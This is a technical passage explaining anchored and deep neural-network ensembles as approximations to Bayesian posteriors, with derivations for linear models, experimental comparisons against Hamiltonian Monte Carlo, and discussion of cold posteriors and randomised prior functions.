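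An early draft compares starting a network at its anchors to starting an ordinary network at zero, the centre of ordinary weight decay, which people also avoid. The analogy is loose, because a network of zeros fails when its hidden units are all identical, and random anchors don't have that problem. The scale of the anchors seems a likelier reason to start elsewhere, since a prior can describe plausible functions and still give bad starting values for gradient descent. On the concrete data, the anchors have a standard deviation of 6.3 for hidden biases and 2.2 for input weights, while usual starting values are well below 1.

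If a network starts from a point other than its anchor, some of its weights may not reach the anchor during training. Unused weights, which have no effect on the training fit, are moved only by the penalty. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, each step closes a fraction $2\eta\gamma_i/N$ of the remaining distance. With the concrete settings and a constant learning rate of 0.05, about 30,000 steps would bring an unused output weight almost exactly to its anchor, but would take an unused input weight only 3% of the way. Pearce and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients, so even a weak pull moves a weight at a normal pace. Switching optimiser or stopping early may leave unused weights that still reflect the starting distribution instead of the prior.

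### Where the method came from

The idea of randomly perturbing an optimisation problem, solving it, and treating the solutions as posterior samples predates its use in neural networks. Pearce and colleagues trace it to work on inverse problems, where one infers hidden causes from measurements, and in particular to randomise-then-optimise, a 2014 method by Bardsley and others. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, arrived at it independently. Lu and Van Roy published ensemble sampling in 2017, and Osband and colleagues followed with randomised prior functions, which add a fixed random network to each member. Pearce and colleagues call this family of methods randomised MAP sampling, since each solution is a MAP estimate for a slightly altered problem.

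The methods from reinforcement learning add noise to both the training targets and the centre of the prior, which gives exact posterior samples for linear regression. Pearce and colleagues saw two obstacles to using this approach with neural networks. All the weights share one set of targets, but each weight probably needs different noise, and it is unclear how to add Gaussian noise to a class label. Anchoring randomises only the centre of the penalty, which the modeller controls completely, so it works with any likelihood.

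The method took its present form over about two years. The first paper, written for a 2018 workshop, used a single penalty coefficient for all weights. The researchers knew of only one earlier work that pulled weights towards non-zero values, and its purpose was to keep a network from forgetting tasks it had learned. They tried a ten-member ensemble on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, using the ensemble's uncertainty to decide when to explore. Anchoring gave no improvement over an ordinary ensemble, and they suggested that protection against overfitting may have little value in a task without noise.

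Later that year, Pearce, Zaki and Neely (2018), in *Bayesian Neural Network Ensembles*, introduced the matrix $\Gamma$ and derived the distribution that the anchors should come from. This distribution is wider than the prior by an amount that is impractical to compute for a neural network, so they drew the anchors from the prior itself and argued that the difference vanishes as the network's width grows. The claim was later weakened, and the main paper's subtitle changed from "Bayesian Ensembling" in an early draft to "Approximately Bayesian Ensembling" in the version published in 2020.

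### Anchoring with a learned variance

One constant noise level is a poor fit for data that are noisier in some places than in others. Sengupta, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembling geophysical models with Bayesian Neural Networks*, combined anchoring with the learned variance of a deep ensemble. Each member outputs a mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2(x)$ and minimises

$$\text{Loss}_j = \sum_{n}\frac{(y_n - \mu_j(x_n))^2}{\sigma_j^2(x_n)} + \sum_n \log \sigma_j^2(x_n) + \sum_i \frac{(w_{j,i} - a_{j,i})^2}{\sigma_{p,i}^2}.$$

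The first two sums add up to twice the Gaussian NLL, up to a constant. The penalty coefficient is now one over the prior variance, because the noise variance has moved into the data term. If $\sigma_j^2$ is the same for every input and is held fixed, multiplying the loss by it gives the original anchored loss, apart from a constant and the factor $1/N$. Members are combined using the deep ensemble formula, with divisor $M$. In regression, this version differs from a deep ensemble only in the penalty, so it suits a controlled comparison. It also includes the prior on the weights that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues left for later work.

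Sengupta and colleagues used an anchored ensemble to combine 15 climate models that simulate the amount of ozone above each point on Earth. Each climate model is better in some regions and seasons than in others. Each network in the ensemble takes a place and a time and outputs a weight for each climate model, a correction for errors that all the models share, and a noise variance. The researchers trained 65 networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 units, on 1.8 million observations.

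The researchers put much of their effort into the prior, which they checked by drawing random untrained networks and examining their predictions. For example, in a demonstration with three climate models, they varied the prior standard deviation of the raw scores that determine the models' weights. A value of 0.1 kept every combination close to a plain average, while 4.0 gave nearly all the weight to a single model. They chose a value near 1, which makes most combinations plausible in advance. They also gave the noise a positive prior mean, based on what they knew about the quality of the observations. Learning the variance thus means the modeller doesn't have to fix the noise level, but they still have to choose a prior for it.

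On synthetic data with three known noise levels, a 50-member ensemble recovered the noise, and 95.4% of the later test points fell within two standard deviations, as expected for a Gaussian. On the real data, Sengupta and colleagues held out the last three years, for which the ensemble's RMSE was 49.4% below that of a weighted average of the climate models. In the extrapolation test, 91.9% of points fell within two standard deviations, so the intervals were slightly too narrow. The baselines were averages of the climate models and standard interpolation methods, and didn't include an ordinary deep ensemble. The results show that the combination works on a large data set, but without that comparison they don't isolate the contribution of the anchors.

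### Training members one after another

Each new member of an anchored ensemble normally requires a full training run. Sequential anchored ensembles (SAE; Delaunoy and Louppe, 2022) shorten training by starting a new member from the trained weights of one with nearly the same anchor. The two members should have nearly the same solution, so the second can finish training quickly.

The first member trains in the usual way. Each later anchor is a small random step from the previous one, and each later member starts training from the previous member's solution. New members are added until the training budget runs out. The steps must be small to keep each member's training short, but over the whole run the anchors must still spread out like independent draws from the prior.

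Delaunoy and Louppe achieve both with a guided walk, which moves each anchor value separately. The value keeps moving in one direction by random amounts. The walk always accepts a step to a point of higher prior density. It accepts a step to a point of lower density with a probability equal to the new density divided by the old one. If it rejects the step, the value stays where it is and reverses direction. For example, if the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, a value climbing from −1.5 cannot turn back before it passes zero, and at 1.0 it has a 90% chance of accepting a step to 1.1. The value therefore sweeps back and forth across the prior, while an ordinary random walk would change direction more often and take much longer to cover it.

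Their image and text experiments gave the first member of each chain 100 epochs and every later member only two. Larger budgets paid for several independent chains, which can run in parallel. An ordinary anchored ensemble spends 100 epochs on each member, so the same budgets produce ensembles of very different sizes:

| Training budget (epochs) | Members, anchored ensemble | Members, sequential | Chains |
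|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 51 | 1 |
| 500 | 5 | 152 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 351 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4,510 | 10 |

Delaunoy and Louppe compared both methods' predictions with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes close to the true posterior. With a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and the largest budget, the sequential ensemble's top class matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's on 90.3% of images, compared with 86.2% for the ordinary anchored ensemble. With the smallest budget, the ordinary ensemble was ahead, 80.4% to 78.2%. On film reviews, it was still slightly ahead at 10,000 epochs, 92.6% to 91.6%, and it was also slightly better on a set of regression problems at every budget.

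The 4,510 members are far from independent, since neighbours in a chain are nearly identical. A chain may also stay in the basin where its first member landed. Delaunoy and Louppe don't know why the results vary between data sets, but suspect that some posteriors are hard to cross in small steps and that fresh starting weights help there. The two ensembles have equal training budgets, but at prediction time the larger one has to store and run 45 times as many networks.

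## How close each method comes to a Bayesian posterior

Pearce and colleagues designed anchoring so that the members' trained weights would approximately follow the posterior distribution. For a linear model, exact calculation shows that the weights have the correct mean but too small a spread. For neural networks, the match has to be measured experimentally. Deep ensembles were not originally designed to approximate a posterior, but several groups have since measured how closely their predictions match those of the true posterior.

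### Anchoring in a linear model

Suppose that the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian functions of the weights. The prior has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma_{\text{prior}}$, a matrix with each weight's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of weights elsewhere. The likelihood peaks at $\mu_{\text{like}}$, the weights that fit the data best, and its covariance $\Sigma_{\text{like}}$ is small when the data determine the weights precisely. Linear regression with Gaussian noise meets this assumption exactly. The posterior is then Gaussian too, with covariance

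$$\Sigma_{\text{post}} = \big(\Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1} + \Sigma_{\text{like}}^{-1}\big)^{-1}.$$

A member with anchor $a$ minimises

$$(w-\mu_{\text{like}})^T\Sigma_{\text{like}}^{-1}(w-\mu_{\text{like}}) + (w-a)^T\Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1}(w-a),$$

and setting the gradient to zero gives its trained weights, the MAP estimate as a function of the anchor:

$$\hat w(a) = \Sigma_{\text{post}}\big(\Sigma_{\text{like}}^{-1}\mu_{\text{like}} + \Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1}a\big).$$

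Setting $a = \mu$ in this formula gives the posterior mean. Because $\hat w$ is linear in $a$, anchors centred on $\mu$ produce trained weights centred on the posterior mean, so the average prediction of a very large anchored ensemble matches the posterior mean prediction.

The spread of the trained weights depends on the spread of the anchors. If the anchors have covariance $\Sigma_{\text{anc}}$, the trained weights have covariance $\Sigma_{\text{post}}\Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{anc}}\Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{post}}$. Setting this equal to $\Sigma_{\text{post}}$ and solving gives the anchor covariance that recovers the posterior exactly:

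$$\Sigma_{\text{anc}} = \Sigma_{\text{prior}} + \Sigma_{\text{prior}}\Sigma_{\text{like}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{prior}}.$$

The anchors should therefore be more spread out than the prior, and the more precise the data, the wider they should be. In practice nobody knows $\Sigma_{\text{like}}$ for a neural network. Pearce and colleagues trained a network of 8.7 million weights on CIFAR-10, and the matrix for that network would have about 75 trillion entries. They drop the second term and draw the anchors from the prior itself, which changes the covariance of the trained weights to

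$$\Sigma_{\text{post}}\Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{post}} = \Sigma_{\text{post}} - \Sigma_{\text{post}}\Sigma_{\text{like}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{post}}.$$

The subtracted matrix is positive semidefinite, so in an anchored ensemble of linear models, the model variance of each prediction is at most the Bayesian posterior variance.

The size of the error is easiest to see with a single weight whose prior variance is 1.

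| Likelihood variance | Posterior variance | Anchored variance | Anchored ÷ posterior standard deviation | Anchor variance needed for exactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (flat likelihood) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.000098 | 0.10 | 101 |

The anchored standard deviation equals the posterior standard deviation multiplied by the ratio of the posterior to the prior standard deviation. The more the data narrow a weight's distribution, the more the ensemble understates the remaining uncertainty. The middle row is the one-weight model from the earlier sections. At $x = 10$ its exact model variance is 50, but even an anchored ensemble with infinitely many members would give only 25.

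The error matters more for predictions far from the data. The bottom row describes 100 observations at $x = 1$ with noise variance 1. For a new observation at $x = 1$, the total standard deviation is 1.005 under the exact posterior and 1.000 under the anchored ensemble, because data noise dominates both. At $x = 10$, far from the data, the figures are 1.41 and 1.00, because the anchored ensemble leaves out nearly all the model uncertainty.

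With several weights, anchoring also distorts the correlations. In an example from Pearce and colleagues with three weights, each with prior variance 2, the true posterior variances were 0.95, 0.59 and 0.64, and the anchored ones were 0.49, 0.22 and 0.22. The largest correlation between two weights rose from 0.32 to 0.59. When the prior has the same variance in every direction, the one-weight rule applies separately along each axis of the posterior. Narrow axes shrink proportionally more than wide ones, which makes the distribution more elongated and increases the correlations. Pearce and colleagues proved that anchoring overestimates the correlation when there are two weights, and their numerical examples suggest that it also does so with more.

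### Noise on the targets restores exactness

The methods from reinforcement learning described in the previous section also add noise to the training targets, and the algebra shows what that noise contributes. In linear regression with input matrix $X$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the likelihood has $\Sigma_{\text{like}}^{-1} = X^TX/\sigma^2$. Give each member its own anchor from the prior and its own copy of the targets, $y + \eta$, where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The trained weights are

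$$\hat w = \Sigma_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{X^T(y+\eta)}{\sigma^2} + \Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1}a\right).$$

The anchor contributes $\Sigma_{\text{post}}\Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{post}}$ to their covariance, as before, and the target noise contributes $\Sigma_{\text{post}}\Sigma_{\text{like}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{post}}$. The sum is

$$\Sigma_{\text{post}}\big(\Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1} + \Sigma_{\text{like}}^{-1}\big)\Sigma_{\text{post}} = \Sigma_{\text{post}}.$$

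In the one-weight model with a likelihood variance of 1, the loss becomes $(2 + \eta - w)^2 + (w - a)^2$. The trained weight is $1 + (a + \eta)/2$, and its variance is $(1 + 1)/4 = 0.5$, which matches the posterior variance. With a likelihood variance of 0.01, the target noise $\eta$ accounts for 99% of the posterior variance and the anchor $a$ for only 1%.

Anchoring therefore leaves out the variance caused by random noise in the training targets, the same variance that bootstrapped deep ensembles are meant to capture.

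Lu and Van Roy, and later Osband and colleagues, applied the noise that suits linear regression directly to neural networks. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that this has had some empirical success, but it does not reproduce a network's true posterior.

### Two cases where anchoring is exact

Let $\lambda$ be the share of the prior variance that remains in a given direction under the exact posterior. Under the anchored ensemble, the share is $\lambda^2$. The two agree only when $\lambda$ is 0 or 1, and the absolute gap, $\lambda - \lambda^2$, is largest when $\lambda$ is one half. Pearce and colleagues identify two situations in which $\lambda$ is 0 or 1 in every direction.

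Unused weights have a share of 1. In the MNIST digits, for example, some corner pixels are black in every training image, so the weights attached to them never receive any input. The likelihood does not depend on such a weight, so its posterior is the same as its prior. In a fully trained member, the weight equals its anchor, which is a draw from the prior. This holds even if the likelihood is not Gaussian.

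Anchoring gives the correct posterior variance for perfectly correlated weights when the data fix some combinations of the weights exactly and leave others at their prior variance. Suppose the model is $y = (w_1 + w_2)x$, each weight has a prior variance of 2, and the data fix the sum exactly. The difference between the weights keeps all its prior variance. Each weight then has a posterior variance of 1, half its prior variance, and anchoring reproduces that value. For a single weight whose variance the data had halved, anchoring would give half the correct variance.

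A share close to 0 is almost an exact case in absolute terms, but the relative error can be large. In the row for a likelihood variance of 0.01, the share is 0.0099 and the standard deviation is ten times too small. This does little harm near the training data, where data noise hides the error, but it does harm predictions that multiply the weight by a large input.

### Are real networks near those cases?

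On small problems, the predictions of anchored ensembles look very close to those of exact methods. Pearce and colleagues attribute this to the two special cases, both of which arise in their networks because ReLU units output zero for any input below a threshold. In one case, a unit is off for every training input, so its outgoing weight has no effect on the network's output for those inputs. In the other, two units switch on between the same two neighbouring training points, so their outgoing weights cannot be distinguished from the data and are perfectly correlated.

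Pearce and colleagues checked the second claim on a network with two hidden units and two data points. The exact posterior variances of the outgoing weights were 0.169 and 0.338, and the anchored ensemble's were 0.166 and 0.338. They add that widening a network should create more unused and strongly correlated weights. But the example is small and built to have the property, and the calculation holds the hidden layer fixed, so it shows that exact cases can occur in a network but not what share of a trained network's weights belongs to them. They also leave open whether the cases are common outside fully connected networks.

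The theory also assumes that the likelihood is Gaussian in the weights. To support this, Pearce and colleagues took trained two-layer networks, chose four weights at random, and varied each one while holding the others fixed. The likelihood curves were roughly bell-shaped, or flat for unused weights. This tests one weight at a time near one solution, so it does not show the joint shape of the likelihood over millions of weights, or its shape far from that solution.

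The main difficulty is that the posterior of a deep network has many modes, and each member of an anchored ensemble probably ends in a different one. Pearce and colleagues reply that many modes are copies of each other, for instance with the neurons in a different order, so it shouldn't matter which copy a member finds. Experiments described earlier weaken this reply. Independently trained networks differ in their predictions as well as their weights, and Kwok and colleagues found that reordering neurons did not remove the barriers between networks. If the modes are truly different, the exact posterior weights each one by its probability, while an anchored ensemble weights it by how often training lands there. The extra variety between modes might offset some of the missing variance, but the linear theory doesn't guarantee it. Pearce and colleagues saw no harm from multiple modes in their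 one-dimensional plots.

### The Gaussian process test on Boston housing

The plots were judged by eye, so Pearce and colleagues also measured the match on a real data set of 506 Boston-area neighbourhoods with 13 inputs each. They trained anchored ensembles on half the data, then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the ensembles' predictions on the other half with those of the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide ReLU network. They tested hidden layers of 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 units and ensembles of 3, 5, 10, 20 and 40 members, and averaged each result over ten runs.

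The divergence fell as the networks widened and the ensemble grew. A small difference remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units, and also on the toy problems. Pearce and colleagues also drew samples from the Gaussian process itself, in place of trained networks, to show how much of the divergence comes from having few members.

The width trend has two causes that the test cannot separate. Part of the improvement comes from the Gaussian process becoming a more appropriate reference as width grows, since it is not the true posterior of a narrow network. The remaining residual is consistent with the linear theory, under which the anchored variance should be too small wherever the data are partly informative, but imperfect training could also leave a residual. The next section covers a theory of how infinitely wide networks train, which describes the variance more precisely.

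### Deep ensembles as Bayesian averaging

If the members of a deep ensemble were linear models with enough data, they would all be identical, so any resemblance to a posterior must come from the many basins of a neural network's loss. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that these basins are enough to make a deep ensemble a form of Bayesian averaging.

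A Bayesian forecast is an integral that averages the predictions of all weight settings, weighted by the posterior. Approximating it well requires points where the posterior is high and the predictions differ, which need not be random draws from the posterior. Two weight settings in the same basin tend to predict nearly the same thing, so the second adds little to the average, while a setting from another basin adds a lot. Popular approximations such as variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior (typically a Gaussian that ignores correlations between weights), describe a single basin in detail. A deep ensemble takes one point from each of several basins.

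Wilson and Izmailov also answer the objection that ensembles behave differently from a Bayesian average as data accumulate. A Bayesian average assumes that one weight setting is correct and increasingly concentrates on it. Some ensembles never do this, because they combine their models into something no single model could represent. But the members of a deep ensemble share one architecture and one data set, so Wilson and Izmailov expect them to converge in the same way as the posterior.

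Their experiment used a small one-dimensional regression problem with gaps between clusters of points. For the reference, they combined 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow sampling method from the previous section. A deep ensemble of 50 networks came closer to this reference than variational inference did, and its distance shrank quickly as they added networks. Variational inference stayed about as far away with more samples, and it was far too confident in the gaps.

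A deep ensemble gives every member equal weight, however much posterior probability surrounds it, so even diverse members may not represent the posterior in the right proportions. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) states the underlying assumption that the posterior can be replaced with an average of point masses, each at a local MAP estimate.

### What distribution the members follow

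Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, worked out which distribution the members actually come from. They treat training as a search for a distribution $Q$ over weights instead of a single weight setting, and minimise

$$L(Q) = \int \ell(w)\,dQ(w) + \lambda\, D(Q, P),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss, $P$ is a reference distribution and $D$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. (Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularisation, not a share of variance.) If $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood summed over the data, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $P$ is the prior and $\lambda = 1$, the minimiser is the Bayesian posterior. Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the regularisation, and gradient descent on the distribution then amounts to training many networks independently from random starts. That is a deep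 ensemble.

Wild and colleagues prove that, after long training, the probability that a member of a deep ensemble sits at a particular minimum equals the probability that its random starting weights lay in that minimum's basin. For example, if 80% of starting points led to minimum A but 80% of the posterior probability surrounded minimum B, about 80% of the members would end up at A. They conclude that deep ensembles are not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense. The theorem assumes that the minima can be counted, which is untrue of large networks, but where members end up depends on the starting distribution even without that assumption.

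To sample the posterior, deep ensemble training needs a penalty from the prior, which ordinary weight decay supplies, and random noise at every step, which keeps the members moving around their basins instead of settling at the bottom. Wild and colleagues call the result a deep Langevin ensemble and prove that it converges to the posterior, given unlimited training time. An anchored ensemble also uses the prior and adds randomness, but each member receives that randomness once, through its anchor.

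The proof made little practical difference on eight regression data sets, where neither the Langevin ensemble nor a version whose members repel one another consistently beat the plain deep ensemble on NLL. The ranking is weak evidence, because on some data sets every method scored poorly. On the protein data, the plain ensemble scored 11.22 and the other two scored 43.20 and 48.80, compared with 2.83 in the original deep ensemble experiments.

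Their explanation for the tie is more useful than the scores. They built a loss with 2,000 identical minima and trained 20 members by each method from the same starting points. The members reached the same minima whichever method was used, and 16 of the 20 shared their minimum with no other member. Noise moved members within a minimum but never out of it. Five or ten members are too few to show how a distribution divides its probability among thousands of modes, so a method that samples the right distribution can look the same as one that doesn't.

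*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) again defends a Bayesian interpretation of deep ensembles, this time as empirical Bayes, in which the data help choose the prior.

### Comparison with long Monte Carlo runs

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) made the most thorough measurement of how close deep ensembles come to a Bayesian posterior, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer ResNet with CIFAR-10, using 512 specialised processors. Each sample took about 70,000 passes over the training data, and the whole run took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch, and left out data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), because neither fits cleanly into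 Bayes' rule.

They then compared cheaper methods with this reference using two measures, agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of test images on which both methods pick the same top class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the methods' class probabilities, averaged over images. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the methods never give probability to the same class. The shifted images are CIFAR-10 test images with added blur, noise and similar corruptions.

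| Method | Agreement, ordinary images | Total variation, ordinary images | Agreement, shifted images | Total variation, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Monte Carlo chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Best cheap sampling method | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| Deep ensemble, 50 members | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
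| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

The first row shows how closely the reference agrees with itself, which is the best any method could reasonably do. On ordinary images, the deep ensemble closes about 71% of the gap between a single network and this limit when measured by agreement, and about 65% when measured by total variation. It comes closer to the reference than variational inference, which people have long regarded as the Bayesian method of the two. Sampling with noisy gradients comes somewhat closer still. The ensemble's predictions were also more confident than those of the reference.

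The reference chains didn't mix perfectly in weight space, so some of the weights still depended on where a chain began. The predictions mixed better, and about 91% of the CIFAR-10 class probabilities passed a standard convergence check. The ensemble was ten times the usual size, and an ensemble of five would probably match the reference less well.

Izmailov and colleagues did not test an anchored ensemble. Delaunoy and Louppe did, in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, but they did not include an ordinary deep ensemble. Their 100-member anchored ensemble had an agreement of 86.2% and a total variation of 0.199, both worse than those of the 50-member deep ensemble of Izmailov and colleagues. Training differed between the two experiments, and the priors may have too, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the anchors. But it provides no evidence that anchoring brings image classifiers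 closer to the posterior.

Adding members brought the anchored ensemble only slightly closer to the Bayesian posterior on CIFAR-10, where total variation fell from 0.225 with two members to 0.199 with a hundred. Most of the difference would therefore remain in a much larger ensemble. On film reviews, total variation fell from 0.180 to 0.086, so the theory may fit better there.

### The 2021 competition

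A 2021 competition on approximate inference in Bayesian deep learning at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predictions as the reference. The sequential anchored ensemble came second in the light track and third in the extended track. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), which describes a later version of the winning method, gives the top three scores and lists the sequential ensemble third, as in the extended track.

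| Entry | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 total variation | Medical images agreement | Medical images total variation | Regression distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IVON (variational) | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Multi-SWAG | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| Sequential anchored ensemble | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 | 0.116 |

Lower is better for total variation and for the regression distance, which compares samples of the predictions. Wilson and Izmailov proposed Multi-SWAG in 2020. It trains several networks independently and fits a Gaussian around each solution, so it is a deep ensemble with some spread added inside each basin. The anchored entry was close to the other two on all five scores and ahead of Multi-SWAG on two.

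The table compares whole entries, each tuned by its own team, and has no row for a plain anchored or a plain deep ensemble. Delaunoy and Louppe's own experiments do include a plain anchored ensemble. On a mixture of ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with a five-layer network and 10,000 epochs of training, it reached 74.6% agreement and the sequential version reached 78.7%. On skin-lesion images, the plain version was slightly ahead, 89.7% to 89.3%.

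### Whether the exact posterior is the right target

All these comparisons assume that a closer match to the posterior is better. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, cast doubt on that. They sampled the posteriors of deep networks carefully and found that the resulting predictions were systematically worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Predictions improved markedly when they sharpened the posterior by raising it to a power:

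$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}.$$

The temperature $T$ is 1 for the ordinary posterior. A value below 1 gives a cold posterior, which counts the evidence more than once. If the true posterior forecasts badly, approximating it more accurately may not be useful.

Sharpening a Gaussian posterior leaves its mean unchanged and multiplies its covariance by the temperature $T$. An anchored ensemble similarly multiplies the posterior variance in each direction by the fraction of prior variance that remains given the data. This acts like a separate temperature for each direction, lowest where the data are most informative and exactly 1 for unused weights. A deep ensemble with weight decay keeps only the posterior's peak in each basin, which corresponds to the limit $T \to 0$ there. If a sharpened posterior predicts better, the variance that both methods lose may be partly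 a benefit.

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, replied that the usual set-up overstates the data noise. The labels in MNIST and CIFAR are very reliable, but the standard Bayesian network models them as much noisier. In linear regression, lowering the temperature corrects this, because the posterior at temperature $T$ is the exact posterior for noise variance $T\sigma^2$ and prior variance $T\sigma_p^2$. Adlam and colleagues show that for Gaussian process regression every positive temperature matches an exact posterior under a modified prior. This equivalence does not hold for classification, where they defend low temperatures only as a closer match to what people believe about the labels.

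Izmailov and colleagues disputed the finding by Wenzel and colleagues that sharpening the posterior improves predictions. In their long Monte Carlo runs, the ordinary posterior, with a temperature of 1, reached 89.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.5% for a deep ensemble. On film reviews, it had the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the temperatures they tried. They then reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues and found that the benefit of sharpening disappeared without data augmentation. Augmentation effectively gives a model more data than the likelihood counts, so a sharper posterior may be reasonable when it is used.

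The exact posterior still handles shifted data poorly. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Izmailov and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70.9% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the exact method, and 77.0% for the deep ensemble, so a closer match to the posterior would have made the ensemble worse in this experiment. A single network did as well as HMC. Lowering the temperature improved HMC considerably on noisy inputs.

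The dispute over the cold posterior effect continues. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) notes that other groups have also found gains from sharpening the likelihood without changing the prior. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures in Bayesian Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, on a set of small video games with 50 random seeds each, and lower temperatures were clearly associated with better play. The choice of prior should matter most early in such training, when data are scarce. In November 2026, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* still described the effect as a sign that the Bayesian model may be wrong.

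## What makes members disagree away from the data

Near a training point, all members make roughly the same prediction because they have been fitted to the same data. Far from the data, members can disagree because training ended in different basins of the loss, because they started from different weights, or because a penalty pulled their weights towards different values. The effects of the starting weights and the penalty differ sharply between unregularised, zero-centred and anchored ensembles.

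### A weight that the data ignore

Take a hidden unit that outputs $\max(0, x - 2)$, and suppose that every training input is below 2. The unit is off for the whole training set, so its outgoing weight $v$ is an unused weight. At $x = 5$ the unit switches on and adds $3v$ to the prediction. Let three members start with $v$ at −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and give them the anchors −1.2, 0.2 and 1.0. After full training, with the unit's incoming weights held fixed for simplicity, the results are:

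| Ensemble | Trained values of $v$ | Added to the prediction at $x = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | −0.3, 0.1, 0.4 (the starting values) | −0.9, 0.3, 1.2 |
| Zero-centred | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Anchored | −1.2, 0.2, 1.0 (the anchors) | −3.6, 0.6, 3.0 |

The spread of the unregularised ensemble depends on the scale of the starting weights, which people choose to make gradient descent work well rather than to represent which functions are plausible. A different scale would have given a different uncertainty at $x = 5$. The zero-centred ensemble has a stated prior, but every member moves to that prior's most probable value, so this unit adds no spread. In the anchored ensemble, the spread equals that of the prior, which the modeller can set.

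Pearce and colleagues found the same differences in whole networks when they compared three ensembles on a sine curve. The unregularised members varied but overfitted, and the zero-centred members were nearly alike. The ensembles shared an architecture, an optimiser and a number of epochs, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty. They reached the same conclusions on a classification problem with 30 points, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference.

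### Agreement without evidence

The members of an unregularised ensemble can also agree where they have no training data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) show this in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* with 11 evenly spaced inputs from −1 to 1, where the target is 5 at the last point and 0 at the others. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 units from different random starting weights. The networks fitted the points exactly and agreed almost perfectly everywhere, including far outside the data.

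Resampling the data makes the members disagree on only one side of the data. A bootstrap sample of 11 points omits the last point, whose target is 5, with probability $(10/11)^{11} \approx 0.35$. About a third of the members therefore train without it, and the ensemble's predictions spread out as $x$ grows large and positive. On the left, every target is 0 in any resample, so the members still agree on 0 however far $x$ moves in that direction.

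Disagreement away from the data matters most in reinforcement learning, where a program has to decide what to try next. If every reward so far has been zero, all its networks may learn to predict zero for every situation, including those it has never encountered, and the program has no reason to explore. Osband and colleagues conclude that the spread in predictions has to come from something other than the data, and a prior provides it.

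Plain ensembles do not always collapse as in this example. The unregularised networks in the sine experiment, which had 1,000 hidden units each and different data, did differ from one another. How much the members of a plain ensemble disagree depends on the size and starting weights of the networks, and the analysis of very wide networks below makes that dependence explicit.

### A random function added to each member

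To make members disagree away from the data, Osband and colleagues give each one a randomised prior function. Member $k$ predicts $f_{\theta_k}(x) + p_k(x)$, where $f_{\theta_k}$ is a trainable network and $p_k$ is a network with fixed random weights. Training adjusts $f_{\theta_k}$ until the sum fits the data. Near the training points, the trainable part cancels the random part. Far from them, training does not force this cancellation, and the members differ because their random functions differ.

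In a linear model this is the same thing as anchoring. Write the anchored loss for a model $x^T\theta$ with anchor $a$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $\sigma_p^2$:

$$\sum_n \big(y_n - x_n^T\theta\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_p^2}\lVert \theta - a\rVert^2.$$

Now let $\phi = \theta - a$ be the distance from the anchor. Because the model is linear, $x^T\theta = x^Ta + x^T\phi$, and the loss becomes

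$$\sum_n \big(y_n - x_n^Ta - x_n^T\phi\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_p^2}\lVert \phi\rVert^2.$$

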